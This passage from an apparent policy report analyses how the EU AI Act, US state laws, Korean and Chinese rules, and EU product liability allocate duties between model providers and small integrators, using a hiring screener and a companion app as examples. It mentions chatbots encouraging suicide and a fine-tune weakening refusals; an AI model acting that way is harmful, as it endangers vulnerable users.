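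A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties therefore has a strong reason to exclude hiring in all its materials, and doing so probably also meets the condition for the opt-out. A company that builds a hiring tool on the system anyway would then carry all the duties and have no claim to help under Article 25(2). It might also be in breach of its contract. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that whoever chooses a high-risk use for a general-purpose system may take on a provider's obligations.

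Article 25(4) offers a firmer basis for help. It applies to both routes and has no opt-out in its text. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information, access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list of parts. A model arguably already counted as a component, so the change mainly removes a doubt. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a foundation model.

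This rule's weakness is that it lets the two companies decide what their agreement says. A five-person firm normally accepts a large provider's standard contract and has little chance of adding a clause about CVs. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, which would at least give the firm a text to cite. Even with good terms, the firm might not know which questions to ask.

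#### How far the duty should go

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism of these rules. Schnurr wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft sells access to foundation models and would benefit from narrower duties, although Schnurr states that his conclusions are his own.

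Schnurr also objects that the Act is written for a simpler supply chain than many products have. Article 25(4) pairs the provider of the high-risk system with each supplier, but the screening company may rent its model through a cloud service and have no contract with the firm that trained it. If its tool can search the web, it also depends on websites whose owners it has no contact with. Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts, so the screening company would ask the cloud service, which would ask the model provider. This would help a small firm by giving it a single contact, but it works only if the cloud service has secured the same rights in its own contract, which Article 25(4) barely addresses.

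He also worries that a supplier with thousands of customers could receive so many broad questions that important ones are held up. He therefore proposes that suppliers should have to answer only what a customer needs to meet a specific duty, and in more detail where their part has more influence on the product's risks. The screening company would lose little under this limit, since the model strongly influences both the scores and the summaries. Suppliers could publish general information, such as how often a model invents qualifications, instead of answering each maker of hiring tools separately. They could keep confidential exchanges for sensitive matters such as detailed test results.

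Another proposal would hurt small integrators more. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses under Article 25(4) as well, unless they know about such a use and have accepted it. He fears that suppliers facing vague or excessive duties might otherwise withhold their products from high-risk fields, including valuable ones like medicine. That risk is real, but his proposal would extend the existing opt-out to Article 25(4), which currently has none. An integrator building a hiring tool would then need a supplier that supports such tools. If no supplier of a good model did, the integrator would be no better off than if suppliers had withheld their models, which is what Schnurr wants to prevent.

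Article 25(5) of the Act protects trade secrets when an original provider helps a new one, and Schnurr points to an explanatory recital that does the same for other suppliers. He suggests that a trusted third party could check the most sensitive information and confirm to the integrator that it is in order. A small firm might prefer this, because a short verdict would be easier to use than several hundred pages of test records.

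### When fine-tuning makes an integrator a model provider

An integrator that fine-tunes a model usually does not become the provider of a new model. Under guidelines it published in 2025, the European Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original.

A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

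Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One-third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

Fine-tuning on ten million tokens is 500,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the screening company would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. Ten million tokens is enough for about ten thousand CVs of 1,000 tokens each, and the company might use only a thousand old CVs.

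An integrator often does not know how much computing power the original training took. If it cannot estimate this, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 70,000 times the computing power used for the fine-tuning in the example. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

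The Commission defends the high threshold on the grounds that it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. A small company can also calculate in a minute whether it meets the threshold. But computing power is a poor measure of what fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards, and Wang and colleagues' objection to such thresholds applies here too. Williams and colleagues proposed a test based instead on whether the developer knowingly made a significant change to those safeguards.

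This matters less for the screening tool, because the company remains the provider of a high-risk system however little it trains, and its conformity assessment has to cover the fine-tuned version. The Act leaves a wider gap for products outside the high-risk categories. If a company fine-tuned a model for a general advice chatbot and accidentally weakened the model's refusals, it would be far below the threshold for model providers and might have no high-risk duties either. Its main remaining duty under the Act would be to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

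#### Models that exclude the EU market

A company can become a model provider without doing any training. Some developers may forbid the use of their model in the EU, perhaps to avoid the Act. Under the same guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and an integrator still sells a product there that contains the model, the integrator counts as the model's provider. The one-third rule does not exempt the integrator, because it applies only to companies that modify a model.

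The integrator would then have to explain to the AI Office how the model was trained and publish a summary of the training data, without access to the data or to information about the training. It would probably also be violating the licence. A small team could easily make this mistake, since it may download a model from a public website in a few minutes and never read the licence. Before choosing a model, the screening company should check whether the model's developer permits its use in the EU.

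### Dates, costs and relief for small companies

The rules take effect in stages. The dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and the Commission's information for model providers.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53 duties for providers of new models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; transparency duties under Article 50 |
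| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for content-generating systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 53 duties for models released before August 2025; deadline for national sandboxes |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The duties for hiring tools were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards were late. These standards matter to small firms because a system that follows an official one is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

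The delay gives the screening company more time to prepare, but it also postpones the suppliers' duties under Article 25, which belong to the same high-risk rules. The company may therefore have to finish most of its preparation before it can legally insist on their help.

#### Transparency duties

Article 50 already applies. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) summarises its main duties: chatbots must identify themselves as automated, AI-generated content must carry a marker that software can detect, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties took effect (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

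The law firm Covington notes that the Commission's draft made system providers responsible for the design work. An integrator that sells a chatbot must therefore make sure it discloses that it is an AI system. This duty does not apply to the screening tool, because applicants do not talk to the model, but it would if the company added an assistant to answer their questions. The CV summaries may need the machine-readable marker because they are generated text. An integrator can provide the marker most easily if its model provider has already built marking into the model's output.

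#### Relief for SMEs

A company's size does not exempt it from the high-risk duties. SMEs may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and a simplified quality management system. Each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company can develop and test a product under an authority's supervision. SMEs get priority and normally pay nothing. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine under the Act, but it must still pay for any damage it causes.

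The sandbox may be the most valuable form of relief for the screening company, because it gives the company's five people access to someone who can tell them whether their test is good enough. Simpler paperwork saves time but does not help them choose realistic CVs for the test.

#### Compliance costs and fines

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk products, beyond what a company would have spent anyway. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for that proposal by the Centre for European Policy Studies and its partners estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A company that already has such a system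 avoids most of that cost, but a five-person start-up probably has none. The simplified version for SMEs could therefore make more difference than any other concession on paperwork.

All these figures are forecasts, because no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. They also depend heavily on what a company already does. A company that already runs paired-CV tests and keeps the results would mostly have to write them up.

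The maximum fines for small firms are low. Breaching the transparency duties or a high-risk provider's duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but SMEs face only the lower of the two. If the screening company has a turnover of €1 million, its maximum fine for such a breach is €30,000, which is within the range Mills reports for the cost of compliance. Because it might not be inspected, a company that cared only about fines would expect to save money by ignoring the rules. The stronger threat is that an authority can order a non-compliant product off the market. Employers may also refuse to buy a hiring tool without the required documents.

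### Enforcement and missing guidance

Enforcement has so far focused on model providers. Heaton reports that in late August 2026 the Commission sent several of them its first requests for information, about model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and of how they had changed their practices in response. It also describes an open letter from three non-profits, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament. The letter urges the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary, and to verify what providers declare about themselves.

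These steps concern dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and they do little to show whether integrators get the documents they need. Integrators have had their own complaints procedure since 31 July 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a system provider report a model provider that it believes has broken Articles 53 to 55. The screening company could use it if it never received the Annex XII information. The channel does not cover Article 25. If a supplier refused to disclose known failure modes or sign a written agreement, the company would have to go to the authority that supervises the high-risk system. A small company may also hesitate to report the supplier its only product depends on.

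The Commission has been slow to explain the rules that matter most to integrators. It was supposed to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the draft came out on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not bind courts, but authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

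The Commission notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists separate guidelines on Article 25, along with guidance on substantial modification and on simplified quality management for SMEs. The Commission's May draft said the Article 25 guidelines were still in preparation. They will have to clarify whether a rented API counts as a model or a system, what wording is enough for the opt-out, and whether a provider that has used the opt-out must still help under Article 25(4). Until then, the screening company can run its own tests, but it needs other information too and cannot yet know how much of that its supplier will have to provide.

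## How US states and Asian countries treat small developers

Under the AI Act, an integrator's duties depend mainly on what its product is for. Lawmakers in the United States and Asia have also based duties on the developer's size, its role in the supply chain, the type of product, and registration with the state. The choice of criterion largely determines whether a small company has any duties.

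A second test of these laws, after the screening company, is a five-person firm that rents a model to run a companion app, a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend. The most serious risk is that the chatbot encourages suicide when a distressed user, perhaps a teenager, mentions it.

### Rules by size: California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines these as people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or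 to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

All frontier developers, large or not, must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Neither five-person company is a frontier developer, even if it fine-tunes a frontier model. The law counts both the original training and the fine-tuning toward a model's computing power, but a frontier developer must itself have used the required amount. The fine-tuning run calculated above for the AI Act would fall short by a factor of about 200 million. The legislature left small firms out deliberately. In its findings, it mentions "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and adds that further legislation may be needed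 if smaller companies' models come to pose catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern and take effect on 1 January 2027. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but changed to a revenue test in 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The act does not regulate deployers as a separate class (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*). Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large frontier developers to pay for an annual independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). New York and Illinois both give developers 72 hours to report an incident (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

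These laws do give integrators some information. California requires the report published with each model to state its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. If a provider prohibited using its model for hiring, the screening company could find out before building anything. But the risk assessments that large developers must summarise cover catastrophes, so they would not help the company judge whether the model scores applicants with foreign names fairly.

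Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition is limited to events such as a catastrophe or a deadly loss of control over a model. It doesn't cover an unfair shortlist, and it probably doesn't cover the suicide of one user after talking to a chatbot.

### Rules by role: Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024, with separate duties for developers and deployers, but never enforced it. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*). In May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on 1 January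 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The 2024 law exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several duties, including a risk management policy and impact assessments. This would have helped a small employer that bought the screening tool, but not the five-person company that made it, because the exemption didn't cover developers. The replacement law drops both duties for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*.

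The new law covers tools that process personal data and produce output, such as scores or rankings, that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The screening tool qualifies. From January 2027 the company must tell each employer what the tool is for, which uses would be harmful or inappropriate, and what data it was trained on. A company that rents its model can describe the training examples it added, but must rely on the provider's disclosures for the rest.

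The provider may owe the small developer nothing under this law. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the law excludes companies that make a component of a covered tool without actually knowing about that use. A provider with thousands of customers will seldom know about a particular hiring tool, and the exclusion gives it a reason not to ask what customers are building.

The employer has more to do. If the tool contributes to a rejection, the employer must, within 30 days, give the applicant a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also offer a simple way to request details such as the tool's version, its developer and the types of personal data used. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that developers and deployers must keep records for three years and that penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. In practice,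 the screening company will have to log which version of the tool scored each applicant, because the employer cannot know this by itself.

None of this requires the paired-CV test, but anti-discrimination law still applies and is a stronger reason to run it. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, courts are to divide fault between developer and deployer by their relative responsibility, and a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. The screening company markets its tool for ranking applicants, so this limit would not protect it from a claim about unfair rankings.

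A small firm could avoid Colorado's law by removing the scores from its hiring tool. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the law doesn't cover tools that only summarise information for a human reader, without a score, ranking or prediction. Colorado's law is clearer than the EU AI Act about whether such a tool is covered. But a bad summary can still lead an employer to turn down an applicant without an interview, and in Colorado the employer would not have to explain the tool's part in that rejection.

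#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the Act's two roles. "AI development business operators" develop and provide AI, and "AI utilization business operators" offer products or services that incorporate it. The second role is close to that of an integrator. Cooley warns that neither role corresponds to the EU's provider or deployer. The screening company, which is a system provider in the EU, would probably be a utilization operator in Korea.

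Although the company has a separate role, ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that the Act contains little detail on the duties of each company in the supply chain. A presidential decree and ministry guidelines have since clarified a good deal, but the guidelines are not binding and will probably change.

The clearest duty is to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or "high-impact" AI. The companion firm can easily do this with a notice on its first screen. The screening company's users are employers, who already know what they bought. The applicants are "affected persons" under the Act, and according to a commentary from the Taiwanese university NYCU, they should receive a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a decision. A company that sees only the scores from a rented model would find it hard to explain those criteria.

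The Act lists hiring as a high-impact area, so the screening company may have further duties to manage risk. Companion apps are not on the list, but the government can add areas by decree, according to CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

Korea also bases some duties on size. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026) covers the Act's transparency duties and its separate rules for frontier AI. The frontier rules are aimed at systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, so they would probably not affect a five-person firm that rents its model. According to the US International Trade Administration, a foreign company may have to appoint a representative in Korea if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) or a million daily Korean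 users. Few five-person firms would reach any of these thresholds. The ministry in charge describes its approach as "minimum regulation". When the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025, Lee (2025) reported in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* that some critics called the result effectively unregulated while others feared for Korean competitiveness.

### Rules by product: companion chatbots in California

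California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) has no threshold for revenue, staff or number of users, so the five-person companion firm has the same duties as a company with a billion users. It must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled
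- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis line
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- report each year, from July 2027, how often it made such referrals and what protocols it has

The firm can add the notices in an afternoon. The protocol is harder, because the firm has to recognise a user who hints at suicide without using the word, and the law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. A team of five programmers is unlikely to include anyone who knows these methods. The company that trained the model may know more about how the model responds to such messages, but SB 243 does not require that company to help unless it offers a companion chatbot itself. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation,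 whichever is greater.

The law excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's operations, so it does not cover the screening tool. It is less clear whether the law covers general chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts disputes over when repeated conversations amount to a sustained relationship.

#### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California added a much more demanding law to protect children, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). SB 1119 replaces SB 243's separate rules for users known to be minors, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027.

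*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a chatbot operator to determine users' ages or give everyone the main protections meant for children. By default, a child may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious, and must submit to independent audits.

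Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must write an assessment of its risks to children. If the operator relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. This requirement partly addresses the objection that benchmarks reveal little about a finished product. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. The companion firm might therefore have to repeat the assessment when its supplier retires a model, much as the screening company might under the AI Act.

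The American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The arithmetic supports this, since a $50,000 audit would cost $10 per user for an app with 5,000 users and a tenth of a cent per user for one with 50 million. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported the law, but a very large company's support is little evidence that a small one can comply.

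The small firm could instead exclude children. It would then avoid the risk assessment, the audits and the default limits, but would still have to check ages and publish how it does so. Many small operators will probably choose this. Children would be safer if the age checks worked and they stopped using such apps or moved to better ones. Children who got past the checks would gain less, because the app would treat them as adults.

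California may also have trouble finding the firms it regulates. Legislative analysts could not say in *SB 1119* how many operators the state has, but they cited an estimate of over 100 companion apps worldwide. A little-known app run by five people may go unnoticed until someone complains.

### Rules by registration: China

In China, a company needs official clearance to offer the public a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that it could shape opinion or help people organise. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, describes two procedures. Filing, the fuller one, includes a safety assessment and goes through the provincial internet regulator to the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Registration is for a service that calls,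 through an API or other means, a model someone else has already filed.

In China, local offices handle registration, and the app must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed filing and 481 apps or functions had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. By the end of June, the number of registered apps or functions had risen to 598 (AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*).

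The companion firm would probably have to register. Its choice of model would matter most, because apps that call a foreign model nobody has filed in China generally can't use the simpler route. A firm that had built its app on an American model might have to rebuild it. According to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a registered firm remains responsible for content controls, complaints, AI labels and unlawful behaviour by its users. The companion firm would also have to consider China's 2026 rules on human-like interactive services, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) includes in its survey of Chinese AI law.

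The screening company would probably not have to register, because it sells to employers rather than the public. AppInChina treats genuine internal use as generally outside the registration system. The company might have to register if a public job site offered the tool to applicants.

This approach helps integrators because the provider's model goes through one safety assessment, and hundreds of small firms can then build on it without repeating that work. The regulator also knows which apps use which model, so it can find them if the model has a fault. Chinese rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, go further. 解 and colleagues explain that where a service could shape opinion or mobilise people, both the company that offers it and the company that supplies its technology must file their algorithms. But this requirement depends on a service's possible influence on the public,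 which has little to do with whether a hiring tool invents a qualification or marks down a candidate for a gap in employment.

### Which designs reach the harm

The two firms would have quite different duties under these laws:

| Trigger | Law | Screening company | Companion firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | None | None |
| Role | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Inform employers, keep records | None |
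| Role | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notify users; possibly manage risks and help explain decisions | Notify users |
| Product | SB 243 and Adam's Law | None | Crisis protocol, notices, yearly reports, age checks; risk assessment and audits if it admits children |
| Registration | China's filing and registration rules | Probably none | Use a filed model, register, control content |

Laws that apply only above a threshold of revenue or computing power exempt small firms completely. Such thresholds suit dangers that only the most powerful models pose, but a firm's size is unrelated to whether its software shortlists applicants unfairly or how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. A state that has only such a law leaves those harms to its older laws, such as those on discrimination.

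The product rule most directly targets the harm a small firm is likely to cause, because lawmakers started from that harm and asked who could prevent it in the finished product. It is also the most expensive approach for a small firm, and it does not cover products that lawmakers did not anticipate. Colorado's law covers the screening company at a low cost, but it mostly requires the company to pass on information, and a company that has never run the paired-CV test has little to pass on about bias.

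A better rule for small integrators would probably combine two of these designs. Whether a developer has a duty would depend on the type of product, as in California. The model's provider would first have to complete a safety assessment, as in China, and share the results, so the integrator would have to test only what is specific to its product. The AI Act comes closer to this than any of the laws above, but its high-risk duties do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Colorado's law and the main duties of Adam's Law also start in 2027, so nobody can yet compare how much harm the designs prevent.

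## Who pays when a product causes harm: liability law and court rulings

Most of the laws described so far govern what companies must do before they sell a product or while they run it. Liability law determines who pays once a product has harmed someone. Liability may be fault-based, which means the injured person must show that the company was careless, or strict, which means even a careful company pays.

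### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies strict liability rules to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and it treats the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as the system's manufacturer. The screening company and the companion firm are therefore both manufacturers.

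The old directive still governs products first sold before that date. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so a companion app launched in 2025 might come under the new rules if its maker switches it to a different model.

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The European Union adds in the recitals, the explanatory part of the text, that discrimination and purely financial loss should not by themselves trigger liability. This excludes most claims over the screening tool, since an applicant who loses a job because of an unfair score has suffered discrimination and purely financial loss.

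The companion firm is much more exposed, since its most serious risk is a user's injury or death. It might argue that its chatbot only supplies information, which is not a product under the recitals. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper column with wrong health advice was not a defective product. But unlike a newspaper's fixed text, a chatbot's replies are generated as the software runs, and according to the recitals, software can cause damage through its execution. No court has yet applied the new rules to this question.

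A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The same standard applies to small firms. The European Union explains in the recitals that a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is not enough. A firm can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This includes the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just what the firm's developers knew. Some countries may refuse this defence, and Finland plans to, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

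### When the model is the defective part

Suppose the companion chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm himself. He survives but has €300,000 in medical costs and lost income. The companion firm is liable for the whole app, including components made by others. A rented model is probably a component, because the Directive's definition includes intangible items and connected digital services. If the model was itself defective and made the app defective, its provider is liable too.

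The two companies are then jointly and severally liable, so the user can claim the full amount from either, though not twice. If the companion firm has only €50,000, he can collect the other €250,000 from the provider. Joint liability eases the judgment-proof problem, but only when the model is defective.

The provider has a defence if it can prove that the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the integrator's instructions. The defence would be strong if the companion firm's system prompt told the model never to break character or mention outside help, and weak if the model had encouraged self-harm under an ordinary prompt in the provider's own tests. Many real cases will probably fall in between, such as when a harmless-looking prompt and a very long conversation together weaken the model's safeguards. The provider has to prove the defence, but it will usually have better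 records and more lawyers than a team of five.

The integrator also bears most of the risk from changes after launch. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. This defence does not cover defects caused by software still within the manufacturer's control, including supplier updates it has authorised. If the provider changes the hosted model and the app becomes dangerous as a result, the companion firm cannot rely on tests it ran before the change.

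An integrator that uses a free model can be left as the only company liable for the model's defects. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects. It is uncertain whether a large company's downloadable model qualifies for this exemption, because the release may serve the company's business and the licence may restrict use. If the model does qualify, the integrator cannot count on the large company to share the damages.

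#### Access to evidence

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to compile it in an understandable form. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a legal requirement to build in logging. A company that neglects its duties under the AI Act could therefore find it harder to defend itself.

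A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the harm, excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

To do so, the companion firm would need to keep the conversations, each version of the system prompt and the results of its tests on messages that hint at suicide. It cannot hand over the provider's test results if it never received them, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A claimant who wants those results therefore has a good reason to sue the provider as well.

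#### Small makers of software components

After paying the injured person, one liable company can try to recover money from another under national law. Under the Directive, a small software maker is protected from such a claim if the manufacturer that builds its software into a product has agreed by contract to waive repayment. The software maker must be a micro or small enterprise, which in EU law means fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover or assets, counting any partner and linked companies. The injured person can still sue the small company for the full amount.

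This clause is of little use to most integrators, because they buy the component from a large company rather than supply it to one. It would help the screening company only if the company licensed its CV summariser to a big maker of personnel software and that maker agreed to the waiver. The Directive does not stop a model provider from limiting what it owes an integrator, because Article 15 bans only limits on what is owed to the injured person.

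*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this clause out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

The Directive takes effect only through national laws. Each member state has to pass its own by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the date. The table gives Reed Smith's count from August, updated for Germany.

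| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law in August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only in August | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress in August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

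The German parliament passed its law in October, and it takes effect on time (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden's proposed starting date is 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria had published a draft by November but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Januschewsky, who builds software himself, thinks the new liability matters more to small software makers than the AI Act does. He is probably right about the companion firm, because the AI Act requires little of the firm beyond transparency, while a single injury claim could bankrupt it.

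A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have done more for job applicants. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove where AI was involved, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for such rules again, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Without such rules, a rejected applicant has to rely on national law, including the laws against discrimination.

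### Component makers in North America

Under the component-parts doctrine in American law, a company that supplies a part for someone else's product is liable if the part was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the maker of a sound, general-purpose part, such as an electric motor, is not liable for a dangerous machine that a customer builds with it. Without this limit, the motor company would need expertise in every customer's machine.

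The argument fits foundation models fairly well, but the participation test could also make providers wary of helping developers. A provider that works closely with the companion firm on its crisis protocol might face a claim it could have avoided by not helping. The American Law Institute's influential summary of the doctrine reduces this risk by stating that technical advice about a component is not by itself substantial participation.

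*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the doctrine on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the companion app Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked on the underlying technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also found it plausible that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the company had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

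The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, compares such a motion to a legal "So what?". Nobody had yet proved what Google did. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether Google made a component or whether the component was defective. Google's alleged relationship with the app was also much closer than a provider's relationship with a five-person customer that signed up online. The case leaves open whether ordinary API access is enough.

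#### A company answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected that argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

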